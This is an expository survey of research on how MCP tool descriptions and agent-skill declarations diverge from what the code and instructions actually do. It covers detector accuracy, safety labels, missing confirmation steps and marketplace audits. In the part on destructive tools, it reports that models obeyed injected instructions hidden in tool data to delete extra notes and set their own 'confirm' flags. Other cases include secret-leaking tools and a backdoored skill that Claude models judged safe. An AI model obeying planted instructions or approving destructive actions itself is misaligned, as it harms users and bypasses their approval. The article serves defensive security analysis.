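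The mismatches were clustered, and 183 servers with three or more flagged tools each accounted for 60% of all cases. On servers with several mismatches, about two-thirds of the flagged tools had the server's most common type of mismatch, perhaps because developers often reuse templates and write their tools in similar ways. A reader who finds one false description on a server therefore has good reason to check the others.

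Overclaimed functionality was the most common type of mismatch, at 35.4% of cases. Shi and colleagues suspect that many developers describe features they intend to build. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8%, or roughly 470 tools, under 3% of the tools with descriptions. The overall rate of one in ten therefore mostly reflects unreliable documentation and, to a lesser extent, hidden danger.

The 24.8% figure probably understates how many tools have undisclosed side effects, because the researchers counted each tool only once, under its main type. A tool with both an overclaimed feature and an undeclared upload might appear only as overclaimed.

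### An order, a PDF and an echo

Three of the real tools that Shi and colleagues inspected by hand have mismatches of more than one type.

The first tool submits orders to the MAX exchange. Its description includes the sentence "A confirmation prompt requires explicit user approval before execution." The code contains no such prompt and sends the order straight to the exchange. A developer who believed the description might reasonably decide not to add an approval step, and an injected instruction could then trigger a trade without anyone seeing it.

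Another tool's description is "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR," but its code uploads the PDF to an external service. Shi and colleagues read the description as a claim that the conversion happens locally, although "local" could also refer to where the file is stored. On either reading, the description doesn't indicate that the document leaves the computer, which could matter a great deal for a contract or a medical record.

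The last is an echo tool, which should return only the message it receives. Its code also adds the value of the SECRET_KEY environment variable to the reply. Nothing goes over the network at that point, so a check for uploads would find nothing wrong. But the key is now in the model's context, and an attacker who can steer the agent could get it out through an email or web tool. A reader looking for the lethal trifecta would have no reason to count an echo tool as a source of private data.

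The order tool is an exception to the rule that over-declaration usually does less harm than under-declaration. A false claim about a safeguard makes a tool look safer than it is, which has the same effect as hiding a capability. The researchers found a similar case in a tool described as running database queries "safely" on a table of salaries. It runs any command it receives without checking it and saves the changes. They don't report how many of the overclaimed features were safeguards, so the 35.4% can't be assumed to be harmless.

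### How many mismatches the detector misses

To test DCIChecker, the researchers randomly chose 200 tools it had flagged and 200 it had passed. Two researchers checked each tool independently, and a third settled disagreements. They found 8 false alarms among the flagged tools and 5 missed mismatches among those it had passed, so the sample contained 197 real mismatches. They also tested each of the two questions separately.

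| What the model was asked | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Whether text and code are consistent | 47.2% | 95.9% |
| Whether text and code are inconsistent | 100% | 78.8% |
| Both, with arbitration | 97.5% | 96.0% |

Every row used the same model and evidence. The model found 93 of the 197 mismatches when asked to confirm that the text and code agreed. When asked to look for disagreement, it found all 197 but also raised 53 false alarms. A model asked whether a tool's code matches its description will probably miss many real mismatches.

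The researchers also made 280 artificial mismatches by altering accurate pairs of text and code. Asking the consistency question alone caught 91.8% of them. Artificial mismatches seem much easier to spot than real ones, so a detector's score on them is a poor guide to its performance on real tools.

The 97.5% recall is also too generous as an estimate for the whole collection. The test sample contained equal numbers of flagged and passed tools, but in the full collection DCIChecker passed about eight tools for every one it flagged. Each mismatch it missed in the sample therefore stands for many more. Shi and colleagues do not adjust for this, but their figures allow a rough calculation:

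- DCIChecker flagged 1,907 tools, and 96% of the flags in the sample were correct, which implies about 1,831 real mismatches.
- It passed 15,123 tools, and 5 of the 200 in the sample (2.5%) were mismatches, which implies about 378 missed.
- Recall is then 1,831 divided by 2,209, or about 83%.

Five errors are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 5.7%, or 124 to 868 missed tools, which puts recall between 68% and 94%. On the central estimate, about 13% of the tools with descriptions have a mismatch, compared with the 11.2% that DCIChecker flagged.

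The same adjustment lowers precision much more for the question that found every mismatch. At least 45 of its 53 false alarms came from tools that DCIChecker had passed. Scaled up to the full collection, those become at least 3,400 false alarms against about 2,200 real mismatches, so the question's precision would fall below 40%. Arbitration makes the method practical for a large survey, although an auditor with only a few tools to check might prefer this question despite the extra false alarms.

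The sample also favors DCIChecker over other detectors, because the researchers used DCIChecker's own verdicts to choose it. DCIChecker had already found 192 of the sample's 197 mismatches. The artificial mismatches give a fairer comparison. DCIChecker found 263 of the 280, while the security scanners Agent Scan, Bandit, Semgrep and MCP-Shield flagged 69, 58, 12 and 8 respectively. Those scanners look for other problems, so a clean result from one of them is little evidence that a tool's description is accurate. DCIChecker was weakest on ambiguous descriptions, where it found 26 of 40. People may also disagree about when a description is too vague.

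### What other surveys measured

In an earlier and larger survey, *Don't believe everything you read*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) report a similar headline figure for a different quantity. They ran a program called MCPDiff on 10,240 servers from three marketplaces. MCPDiff uses a language model to list the features in a server's code and in its documentation, such as its README file. It then estimates what share of the code's features the documentation covers. Features that exist only in the documentation don't count against the server.

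| Share of the code's features documented | Servers | Share of servers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5,303 | 51.8% |
| 80% to 100% | 3,544 | 34.6% |
| 40% to 80% | 1,079 | 10.5% |
| Under 40% | 314 | 3.1% |

The bottom two rows make up the "approximately 13%" of servers that Li and colleagues describe as having substantial mismatches. DCIChecker's one in ten is a share of tools, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. DCIChecker found at least one mismatch in 35% of servers. MCPDiff also differs in that it checks a README, which a person might read before installing the server, rather than the tool definitions that the model receives.

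A coverage score is a poor measure of danger. A server with twenty harmless documented features and one undocumented way to delete data would score about 95%, while a server with a very short README could score badly even if it were harmless. Li and colleagues' examples are more informative than the totals. The documentation for longport-mcp, which connects agents to a brokerage's programming interface, leaves out the functions for submitting and canceling orders. The zerops-mcp server is described as a read-only connection to GitHub but contains a function that changes user information. The mcpx-py server has an undocumented function called killtree that can stop any process on the computer, along with every process it started.

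An agent may not be able to use all of these. MCPDiff starts its analysis from every function that no other function calls, and some of those may not be tools that the server offers. Killtree is part of a framework for building MCP servers and may be there for the framework's own use. In the brokerage case, though, the model might be able to see the order functions in its list of tools even though the person who read the README did not know about them.

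Li and colleagues report no test of MCPDiff's accuracy. When Shi and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description, their version found 38 of 40 artificial data leaks but only 20 of 40 undeclared functions and 26 of 40 undeclared changes of state. The original may perform differently, but if it misses similar problems, the true share of under-documented servers could be higher than 13%.

Popularity was not a reliable sign of good documentation. Among servers with fewer than ten GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, 13.6% fell into the bottom two rows, compared with 24.4% of those with 1,000 to 9,999 stars. The more popular group had only 86 servers, so the difference is uncertain. The very worst mismatches, however, became rarer as popularity rose.

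*From Docs to Descriptions* covers a wider range of faults. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare tool descriptions with code across 10,831 servers and sort the problems into 18 categories. They report 931 cases of undeclared behavior, 773 of missing side effects and 572 of described behavior that did not exist in the code. Undeclared behavior was more common than invented behavior, whereas DCIChecker's totals suggest the opposite. The studies used different categories and models. Wang and colleagues relied on gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and did not use DCIChecker's pair of opposite questions. It is therefore unclear which of the two faults is more common.

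Two of the larger categories help explain why attack surfaces are hard to infer from text. In 3,449 cases the description gave the wrong meaning for a parameter, and in 3,093 it omitted what the tool returns. Missing information about return values was also the main reason MCPSEC's predictions of prompt injection failed.

Wang and colleagues also tested how descriptions affect a model's choice of tool. They gave gpt-4o-mini several servers that did the same job but had different descriptions. The model chose the one with the best description 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. So developers who want agents to use their tools have a reason to write appealing descriptions, and nothing in the protocol penalizes them for describing features that don't exist.

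### Labels that nobody checked

The optional MCP hints, such as read-only and destructive, look easier to rely on than prose because each can only be true or false. Three studies show how often developers use them.

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, requested the tool list of every remotely hosted server in the official registry. Of 9,234 servers, 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, took a random sample of 400 servers that users install on their own computers. Only 195 started without repairs or login details, and those offered 2,766 tools. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* covers 1,856 tools from 100 popular GitHub projects.

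| Sample | Tools | Tools with no hints |
|---|---|---|
| Remote registry servers (Trofimov and Novikov) | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| The same, without the largest publisher | 54,064 | 47.2% |
| Random installable servers (Afsar) | 2,766 | 58.8% |
| Popular GitHub projects (*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities*) | 1,856 | 82.5% |

The share of unlabeled tools ranges from about a quarter to more than four-fifths, depending on the sample. The figure in the top row is low largely because one publisher supplied 45% of all the tools and set all four hints on every one. A single template can therefore shift the figure for the whole registry. Afsar also found that developers tended to label everything or nothing: 72 servers had hints on every tool, 122 had none, and no server fell in between. The remote servers varied more. Of those that used hints and had several tools, 76.7% used more than one combination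 of hints.

At least 52.8% of all tools on the remote servers had a hint marking them as read-only, and 3.1% had one marking them as destructive. The true share of destructive tools is probably much higher. In an audit (described below) of 40 code repositories, 319 of 1,519 tools (21%) could do something destructive, although that audit used a broader definition and a different set of servers.

None of the three studies compared the labels with the tools' code or with what the tools did when called. Their figures cover only the labels that servers send, and when a publisher applies one template to thousands of tools, a label may not reflect a decision about the individual tool. Wrongly marking a tool destructive makes the user answer an unnecessary question, but if a tool is wrongly marked read-only, an application that trusts the label may let it delete files without asking. Only the second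 error helps an attacker, so read-only labels most need checking. A missing label is not evidence of safety or danger, so under the protocol applications should assume the worst.

Written warnings can also be false. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities* counted 7% of descriptions as security-aware based on their text alone, and it would presumably have counted the order tool's false statement about user approval too. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave GPT-4o 792 prompts designed to exploit known flaws in MCP servers, and 56.6% of the attempts succeeded. When they added a warning about the relevant flaw to the tool's description, the rate fell to 6.7%. A warning about the wrong flaw also reduced it, to 9.9%, so an agent's caution is not evidence that a warning is accurate.

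### Destructive tools that run without approval

Tools often lack an approval step, and the order tool is unusual only because its description mentions one. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate that 90% of destructive tools in the official registry have no confirmation step in the server's code (95% confidence interval: 82% to 95%). They define a destructive tool broadly, as one that can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

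The study began with 1,000 code repositories, the 200 with the most stars and 800 chosen at random. A program searched them for tools that looked destructive, based on clues such as the verb "delete" in a tool's name. Two language models then read the code of 366 of those tools, and a third settled disagreements. Human reviewers checked 60 of the results and agreed with 58 of the ratings for how a tool handled confirmation.

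In 40 repositories that the researchers examined in full, the search program had missed 83% of the destructive tools. They corrected for this in the 90% estimate, but the correction depends on few repositories, so the breakdown is much less certain than the total. About 70% of destructive tools had neither a confirmation step nor a destructive label, with an interval of 43% to 88%. Another 20% had only the label.

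A tool's confirmation step may not involve a person. Some tools require the caller to set a parameter such as "confirm" to true, which the model can do itself. Others use an MCP feature called elicitation, in which the server sends a question for the host application to show the user, but not every host supports this. Yao and colleagues found 168 tools that use elicitation by default. When the host did not support it, 100 of them fell back on a parameter that the model could set, 30 ran without confirmation and 38 did not run. A description that mentions user approval could therefore match the code exactly and still be false for users whose host doesn't support elicitation.

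The host can also ask for approval before it forwards a call, but 32 of 41 popular open-source applications and developer toolkits had no approval step by default. In 39, marking a tool as destructive had no effect. When the researchers paired the destructive tools they had sampled with the 25 applications in this group of 41, 60.7% of the pairs would run the tool without approval. These are default settings, which users and organizations can change.

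To test whether an attacker could exploit this, Yao and colleagues built a test server with a tool for deleting notes. The user asked an agent to delete one note, and the list of notes contained a hidden instruction to delete another. The experiment used four developer toolkits and five inexpensive models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never deleted the extra note, but the other four models did in 479 of 960 runs. When the tool had only a destructive label, all 180 attempts at the extra deletion succeeded. When the tool required the "confirm" parameter, the models often set it themselves, even if the hidden instruction didn't mention it.

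Labels would be more useful if applications acted on them. If every application asked for approval unless a tool was labeled read-only or non-destructive, the share of pairs running without approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. Users would also be interrupted much more often. Among tools that the search program flagged but that turned out not to be destructive, the share of pairs requiring approval would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

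The remaining 5.4% are tools whose code can do something destructive without a confirmation step, but whose labels mark them as safe. This is the closest that any of these studies comes to checking labels against code. Including tools that the search program missed raises the figure to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts. Some of these labels may be correct, because the protocol's destructive hint distinguishes destructive changes from ones that only add something. A developer could honestly label a tool that sends emails as non-destructive, whereas Yao and colleagues count sending a message as destructive because nobody can take it back. Such a tool is all an attacker needs to get data out, even if its label is correct.

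## What agent skills declare and what their files contain

Mismatches between declared and actual capabilities appear to be far more common in agent skills than in MCP tools. Wu and colleagues found mismatches in at least 80.0% of 49,943 skills, whereas the rate for tools was about 10%. But other studies of skills found rates as low as 10%, largely because they counted different things.

### Why skills are harder to audit than tools

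An auditor of an MCP tool can compare a short description with the function behind it. A skill's description and behavior are harder to separate because the agent follows the skill's written instructions, so a sentence in SKILL.md can cause an upload just as a line of code can. Wu and colleagues describe a skill presented as a way to connect the agent to a messaging service. Its metadata also includes an instruction to use the skill for every question, and further instructions make the agent silently send each interaction through a background script. Someone who read only the code would find the script but not the instruction to keep running it.

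Many skills contain no code. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, collected 488 skills from GitHub, of which 340 (70%) consisted only of documents. A program can trace data through code, but a person or a model has to judge what an agent would do after reading a paragraph of English.

It can also be hard to tell which parts of a skill are the description. *SkillConsist* (Meng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "run the synchronization script and upload its result", which is prose but is part of what the skill does. A sample command showing a supported option looks like code but serves as a description, because it tells the user what the skill can do. One short claim in the description may also correspond to many steps spread over several files.

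Meng and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4 Pro the files of 500 popular skills and asked it to report inconsistencies between what each skill declares and what it does. The model flagged 66% of the skills that human reviewers had labeled inconsistent, but pinpointed only 14% of the individual mismatches. The researchers' own program, which first separates a skill's declarations from its behavior, flagged 87% of the inconsistent skills and pinpointed 56% of the mismatches.

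### Comparing declared and actual capabilities

Wu and colleagues call their method behavioral integrity verification. They downloaded the skills from OpenClaw's registry in early 2026. For each skill, they used their list of 29 capabilities to build a set D of the capabilities it declares and a set A of those it actually has.

1. To build D, ordinary code reads structured fields such as the header of SKILL.md, and a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the descriptive text.
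2. To build A, ordinary code analyzes the scripts and the model reads the instructions. In Python, the analysis can follow a password from the place where it is stored to the request that sends it out. In JavaScript and shell scripts, it only matches patterns within a single file.
3. A filter discards any capability that the model can't support with a quotation from the skill. This removed 5.7% of the model's claims.
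4. Ordinary code subtracts each set from the other.

The program extracts the two sets separately, so the model never has to decide whether a description matches the behavior. The model still makes many of the judgments about what goes into each set.

The comparison produced 250,706 mismatches, or about five per skill. Of these, 135,187 (54%) were under-declarations, and the rest were over-declarations.

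Wu and colleagues then clustered mismatches with similar explanations, but 34.6% of the mismatches didn't fit any cluster. The 80.0% figure excludes those and counts skills with the same name as one skill. Counting every skill and every mismatch gives 91.0%. A mismatch that resembles no other can still be real, so 91.0% is the more natural figure for the share of skills with a mismatch. Both figures include over-declarations, so neither is the share of skills with an unstated capability.

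File access was the most common kind of under-declaration, followed by running other programs and using credentials. These three made up 60.7% of the 99,202 clustered under-declarations.

### How much depends on a model's judgment

The evidence behind the mismatches varies in strength.

| Source of the evidence | Mismatches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Skills that contain code | 137,221 | 54.7% |
| Under-declarations in skills without code, quoted from the instructions | 41,443 | 16.5% |
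| Over-declarations in skills without code, resting on prose alone | 72,042 | 28.7% |

The last group depends on the model's judgment that the instructions didn't provide something promised in the description, and there is no line of code to check that judgment against. Wu and colleagues also report that 13.9% of capability mismatches have no observed site, because the program inferred them from a combination of other findings.

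To test the extraction, the researchers asked two other models to review 167 capability findings from 69 skills. Gemini 3.1 Pro upheld 73.7% of them, and GPT-OSS 120B upheld 48.5%. A panel that also included Opus estimated that the extraction found roughly 65% to 70% of the capabilities present. A missed capability can hide an under-declaration, or create a false over-declaration by making a working feature look absent.

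Two people, one of them an author of the paper, also reviewed 150 mismatches without seeing how the program had classified them. Both reached an answer on 122, and the evidence supported the capability in 87.7% to 97.5% of those. The lower figure excludes 12 cases in which they agreed on what the skill did but not on which capability that was. If the 28 undecided cases count as unsupported, the range falls to 71% to 79%. The reviewers judged only whether the skill had the capability, not whether its description failed to mention it.

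All three authors work for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products and so has a commercial interest in showing that skills need auditing. The 80.0% therefore deserves scrutiny, although the authors could have drawn a more alarming conclusion than that most mismatches are innocent.

### Oversight or hostile intent

Wu and colleagues attributed 81.1% of the mismatches they classified to developer oversight and 18.9% to hostile intent. The largest category was documentation errors, at 38.2%, and the largest hostile category was credential theft, at 8.2%. Fifteen fixed rules labeled 45.9% of the clustered mismatches. Opus labeled the rest and processed all of a skill's mismatches together so that it could detect multi-step attacks.

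People and models checked the extraction of capabilities, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these checks did not cover intent, so nobody validated these labels. A skill's files also don't directly record what its developer intended. The label "documentation error" therefore describes how the evidence looks, and a careful attacker could make a deliberate omission look like a mistake.

The labelling rules also affect the split between hostile and innocent mismatches. One rule labels over-declarations as innocent unless an earlier rule applies. Over-declarations make up about 40% of the clustered mismatches, so including them raises the share attributed to oversight. If all the hostile labels were on under-declarations, about 31% of the clustered under-declarations would have one.

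Another rule biases the result in the opposite direction. It labels a skill's undeclared use of a credential as theft if the skill also sends data over the network, but the analysis doesn't record where the data goes. The rule could therefore label it theft when a weather skill sends an access key to the weather service that issued it.

A third rule treats every instruction-level capability, such as telling the agent to hide something from the user, as hostile. Wu and colleagues report that 96% of the under-declarations in this category were hostile, but this figure mostly follows from the rule.

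A separate experiment on detecting malicious skills comes closest to testing intent. The researchers gave a model each skill along with the extracted evidence, and added a fixed rule that overrides the model when the evidence shows a high-risk pattern. This system caught 375 of 404 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 11 of 502 benign ones. However, the researchers had generated 360 of the malicious skills using published attack methods. Of the 44 real ones, the system caught 28 (64%).

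One of the real skills edits presentations, as its description says, but a single line in a long JavaScript file also decodes hidden text and gives a remote computer control of the user's machine, reconnecting every 30 seconds. Only the fixed rule detected the attack. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both classified the skill as safe, and Sonnet's response described the suspicious operations as necessary for editing presentations. If a model can mistake an attack like this for normal behavior, some of the mismatches it attributed to oversight may also be hostile.

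### Actions the task doesn't need

A skill can describe itself accurately and still do more than its user wants. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, measured this different problem. (They are a separate, university-based team.) They count an action as over-privileged if the user's request doesn't authorize it or the agent could complete the task without it. For an action a and a request p, the condition is:

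¬Auth(a, p) ∨ Unnec(a, p)

One example is a skill called deep-work, which records a user's work sessions and charts them. If the user asks for the last seven days, the agent only needs to read local records and draw the chart. But the skill also contains instructions to send the report to someone on Telegram, and to collect the computer's network settings and command history and send them out.

The researchers' program, SkillScope, tests skills by running them:

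1. It maps the actions in the instructions and the code, including how one leads to another.
2. A language model, GPT-5.1, discards actions that clearly fit the skill's declared purpose and keeps the doubtful ones.
3. The model writes user requests that should trigger each doubtful action, with sample files where necessary.
4. The program runs the skill twice for each request, once as published and once with the doubtful action removed or disabled. The model then judges whether the request authorized the action and whether the second run still completed the task.

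Of 68,312 skills, 8,328 had at least one doubtful action, and SkillScope confirmed over-privilege in 6,590 (9.6%). In 5,092 of these, the excess privilege came only from the written instructions, so auditing only the scripts would have missed 77% of the over-privileged skills.

One user may ask for a report to be sent to a colleague, while for another user sending it is unnecessary. The skill's description is the same in both cases, so the 9.6% doesn't measure the share of skills with misleading descriptions. The requests also came from a model, so the figure doesn't measure how often real users run into the problem.

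In a test on 200 hand-labeled skills, SkillScope flagged 95 of the 100 over-privileged ones and 6 of the 100 clean ones. At that false-alarm rate, it would flag nearly 4,000 clean skills in the full collection, more than half of the 6,590 cases it reported. But when the researchers reviewed 300 of the reported cases by hand, they judged about 94% valid, after adjusting for how they had chosen the sample.

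Two things may explain the gap. The researchers chose the test skills to cover a range of risky operations, so the clean ones may have been harder to judge than usual. The reviewers also saw SkillScope's explanation of each case, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. The reviewers examined only skills that SkillScope had flagged, so the number it missed in the full collection is unknown.

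### Why published rates differ

The rate of privacy problems can differ several-fold depending on whether researchers count skills or the operations within them. In *SkillPrivus*, Fernandez-Espinosa, Ngong and colleagues (2026) looked for skills that handle personal data in ways that don't fit their stated purpose or ordinary expectations of privacy. Their program flagged 9.7% of 22,158 data operations, such as reading or sending a file. But it flagged 54.5% of the 563 skills, because each skill had about 39 operations on average and one flagged operation was enough to flag the skill. These judgments are disputable. The program agreed with human annotators on 83.2% of operations, but much of that agreement could have arisen by chance because nearly all operations were acceptable.

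| Study | Skills | What counts against a skill | Share of skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, Wang and colleagues | 68,312 from two marketplaces | An action the user's request doesn't authorize or need | 9.6% |
| Meng and colleagues | The 500 most downloaded on ClawHub | A promise the skill doesn't keep, undeclared behavior, or a conflict | 51.8% |
| Fernandez-Espinosa and colleagues | 563 that handle personal data | A data operation that doesn't fit the purpose or privacy norms | 54.5% |
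| Fan and colleagues | 488 from GitHub | A conflict or unkept promise, with omissions mostly ignored | 67.4% |
| Wu and colleagues | 49,943 from OpenClaw's registry | A difference in any of 29 capabilities, in either direction | 80.0% or 91.0% |

A longer list of capabilities also raises the rate, because each item is another chance to find a mismatch. Suppose a program has a 5% chance of finding one on each item, independently of the others. It would find at least one mismatch in 30% of skills (1 − 0.95⁷) if it checked seven broad categories, and in 77% (1 − 0.95²⁹) if it checked 29 capabilities. Real mismatches tend to occur together, so the effect is smaller in practice, but the same arithmetic applies to false alarms.

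Researchers also disagree about whether an undocumented capability counts as a mismatch. Fan and colleagues consider such capabilities typically harmless and exclude them by default, whereas Wu and colleagues regard them as the main risk. Only 1 of the 1,022 mismatches that Fan and colleagues confirmed in the GitHub skills was an under-declared capability. About two-thirds were conflicts between two documents, or between the skill and the software or services it needs, and involved no comparison with code. The 67.4% figure is therefore not evidence of hidden capabilities.

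How an analysis treats blank fields matters even more when the fields are optional. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, found that only 770 of 6,061 skills filled in the field for pre-approved tools, and 59% of those entries understated what the skill's files could do.

Even on the same registry, results depend on which text counts as the description. Meng and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both drew on ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry, a few months apart. Undeclared behavior made up 9% of the mismatches in Meng and colleagues' benchmark and 54% in Wu and colleagues' data, though the benchmark also includes 133 skills from a collection built to test attacks. One likely reason for the gap is that Meng and colleagues accept a declaration anywhere in the skill, while Wu and colleagues generally treat the body of SKILL.md as behavior. If the body mentions an upload but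 the header doesn't, only Wu and colleagues would call the upload undeclared. Their rule suits a user who sees only the header before installing a skill, while Meng and colleagues' rule suits someone who reads all the files.

The mismatch rate also depends on which skills are studied. Fan and colleagues found mismatches in 59.4% of the GitHub skills that contained only documents, compared with 85.8% of those that came with scripts or other resources. A registry where more skills include scripts could therefore have a higher mismatch rate even if its developers were just as careful.

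These rates don't measure how much harm the mismatches do. Fan and colleagues chose 49 mismatches, wrote a task that depended on each one, and ran each task with both the original skill and a repaired version. The repairs raised Claude Haiku 4.5's average score from 0.741 to 0.877, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rose only from 0.870 to 0.893. DeepSeek read the faulty skills as often as Claude did but was better at working around the errors. The scores measured task completion, not whether the agent became easier to attack.

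### One skill under four tests

The same files can pass one test and fail another, as an invented skill called weekly-sales shows. Its header reads "Turn the week's sales files into a PDF report." The body of SKILL.md adds two steps that the agent must take every time. It must convert foreign currencies, using the user's key for an online currency service, and email the report to the sales team. A script looks up the exchange rates, and everything works as the body describes. Every report needs the lookup because the sales files always contain several currencies.

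The table shows how four versions of the skill would probably fare under the definitions used in four of the studies.

| Version of weekly-sales | Capabilities against the header (Wu and colleagues) | Conflicts, ignoring omissions (Fan and colleagues) | Promises against behavior (Meng and colleagues) | Actions against the request (Wu, Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Original | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
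| 2. Header also mentions the script, the online lookup, the key and the email | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 3. Same as 2, but sends email only when asked | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 4. Same as 3, but SKILL.md also promises a spreadsheet the skill can't produce | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The original fails the first test because its header mentions only files. The rule on credentials might label the currency key as stolen. A better header fixes this, but version 2 still fails the last test when a user asks only for a PDF, because the agent also sends an email the task doesn't need. Version 4 contains a false promise that the first test can't detect, since saving a PDF and saving a spreadsheet both count as writing files.

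Version 3 passes all four tests, but its attack surface is much the same as the original's. The agent can still read the sales files, use the key and send email. If an attacker hides an instruction in one of the sales files, the agent may treat it as a request to send the report to someone else.

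## The same skills declared, read and run

An agent skill can look quite different depending on whether someone checks its declared permissions, reads its files or watches it run. Pandey and colleagues did all three with 6,309 skill listings from two marketplaces. Few skill authors had filled in the format's one field for listing tools, and most of their lists were incomplete. The files of about half the skills showed that they could run shell commands, but the sandbox logs recorded a shell call for only about one in twelve. Reading the files or running the skills flagged 3,339 listings as risky, but both methods flagged only 978 of them.

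### How the study worked

Between July 28 and August 25, 2026, the researchers scanned 3,947 listings from skillsmp, which indexes skills hosted on GitHub, and 2,362 from ClawHub. They sampled by popularity, using stars on skillsmp and downloads on ClawHub, and left out the most popular skills, which already attract scrutiny, and those nobody uses. The percentages therefore describe this sample, not either marketplace as a whole. One publisher supplied 266 of the listings, while the median publisher supplied one.

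Each listing went through the same three steps:

1. A language model read every file and noted the skill's capabilities and any signs of risk or malice. Claude Haiku 4.5 read 5,791 of the listings and Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the other 518. Four fixed rules also searched for passwords in the code, commands that download and run an installer, invisible characters, and program files that a reader can't inspect.
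2. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 used the skill in a sandbox, while other software recorded its processes, tool calls and network activity. All but three listings went through this step, most of them only once.
3. A different model assessed the record of the run. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did this for 5,769 listings and a Claude model for five. The remaining 535 have no recorded judge.

The researchers distinguished capability, risk and threat. Capability is what the files show a skill could do. Risk is how serious the resulting exposure would be, which depends on how far the capabilities reach and on factors such as how independently the agent acts. Threat is evidence of malicious intent. About 70% of the listings had at least one elevated capability, such as shell or credential access, 49% carried some risk, and 5.4% were judged suspicious or malicious.

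Three of the five authors work for Metano Labs, which built and operates the scanner. No outside party has evaluated it, and the company has not released its prompts, scoring rules or full results. When the researchers rescanned 89 listings, 84% received the same verdict, and most of the changes involved listings near the threshold. They also read 140 randomly chosen benign listings in full and found no missed threat, which puts the miss rate below about 2.1% with 95% confidence. Their review of the flagged listings was unfinished, so they report no precision. Neither the rescan nor the review of benign listings tested the capability labels, and the comparison with declarations and sandbox runs depends on those labels.

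### A permission list that restricts nothing

The format's only permission-like field, allowed-tools, is an optional list of tools that the agent may use without asking first. Anthropic's example is a skill that saves code changes and lists three commands for the version-control program git. While that skill is active, Claude Code runs those commands without prompting the user, and the user's ordinary permission settings still govern every other tool. The skill's author can only loosen control, so a user who wants to stop a skill from using a tool must add a rule to the permission settings. If a skill comes with a shared project, its list can grant it broad access as soon as the user accepts the project folder as trusted.

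The Agent Skills specification marks the field as experimental, with a warning that support may vary between agents. Willison (2025) cited the field as one place where the specification is "quite heavily under-specified".

The list also can't express access to credentials or environment variables. The nearest alternative is a free-text compatibility line of up to 500 characters, such as the specification's example "Requires git, docker, jq, and access to the internet." A person can learn something from a line like that, but a program can't reliably check it against code. Pandey and colleagues left both kinds of access out of the comparison because including them would have made every listing appear to understate its capabilities.

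Of the 6,061 listings with a readable header, 770 (12.7%) used the field. The researchers compared those lists with the files on the five capability classes that both could express.

| Pre-approved tools compared with the files | Listings | Share of the 770 |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 166 | 22% |
| Leave something out | 300 | 39% |
| Include something the files don't need | 147 | 19% |
| Do both | 157 | 20% |

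In all, 59% of the lists understated the skill and 39% overstated it. The 157 in the bottom row count toward both. The omissions were mostly shell and network access, and the additions were mostly file reading that the skill didn't need.

Listings on ClawHub used the field more often than those on skillsmp, but less accurately. On ClawHub, 17.7% of listings used it, and 88% of those understated the skill. On skillsmp, 9.9% used it, and 31% of those understated the skill.

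"Understate" is a harsh word for some of these cases, because an author may leave the shell off the list so that the agent asks the user before each command, which is the cautious choice. The 59% shows that the list is a poor guide to what a skill can do, but not that most authors were careless or dishonest. It also isn't comparable with the mismatch rate of at least 80% that Wu and colleagues found across OpenClaw's registry, because that rate took the skills' descriptive text into account.

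Listing a tool the skill doesn't need is more dangerous here than omitting one it does, which reverses the usual ranking of the two errors. The agent still has to ask before using an omitted tool, unless the user's settings already allow it, but it can use a listed tool without asking. Suppose a skill for formatting documents pre-approves a command for sending files and never uses it. An attacker who hides an instruction in a document could then have the agent send a file without the user seeing a prompt. Most of the unneeded entries were for reading files, which is less dangerous than sending them but can still supply the private data that an attack requires.

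Even an accurate list may not help much, since an entry for unrestricted shell access doesn't tell a reader which commands the skill runs.

The sandbox runs provide a little evidence that doesn't depend on a model's reading of the files. In 91 of the 770 listings, the run recorded at least one of the comparable capabilities, and in 54 of those it recorded one that the author hadn't listed. Some of the recorded activity may have come from the test agent.

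### Why Android apps asked for too much

Earlier research on software permissions found the opposite error. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) examined 940 apps and found that about one-third requested permissions they did not need.

Android 2.2, the version studied, had 134 permissions. An app had to list the ones it requested, and Android showed the list to the user before installation. Android also enforced the list. When an app tried to read the user's contacts, for example, a separate part of the system checked whether the app had the necessary permission. The app's own code couldn't skip this check because it happened outside the app. The operating system's core controlled internet access in a similar way.

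To find unneeded permissions, Felt and colleagues first had to work out which Android functions required which permissions. They modified Android to record its own permission checks and then called its functions automatically, covering 85% of the programming interface. Their program, Stowaway, compared the functions each app used with the permissions it requested. More than half of the apps that requested unneeded permissions had one extra, and only 6% had more than four.

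The researchers attributed many of the errors to poor documentation. Android's official documentation listed permission requirements for 78 functions, while the researchers' tests found requirements for 1,259. Developers had to guess or ask on message boards, and some added permissions in the hope of making an app work.

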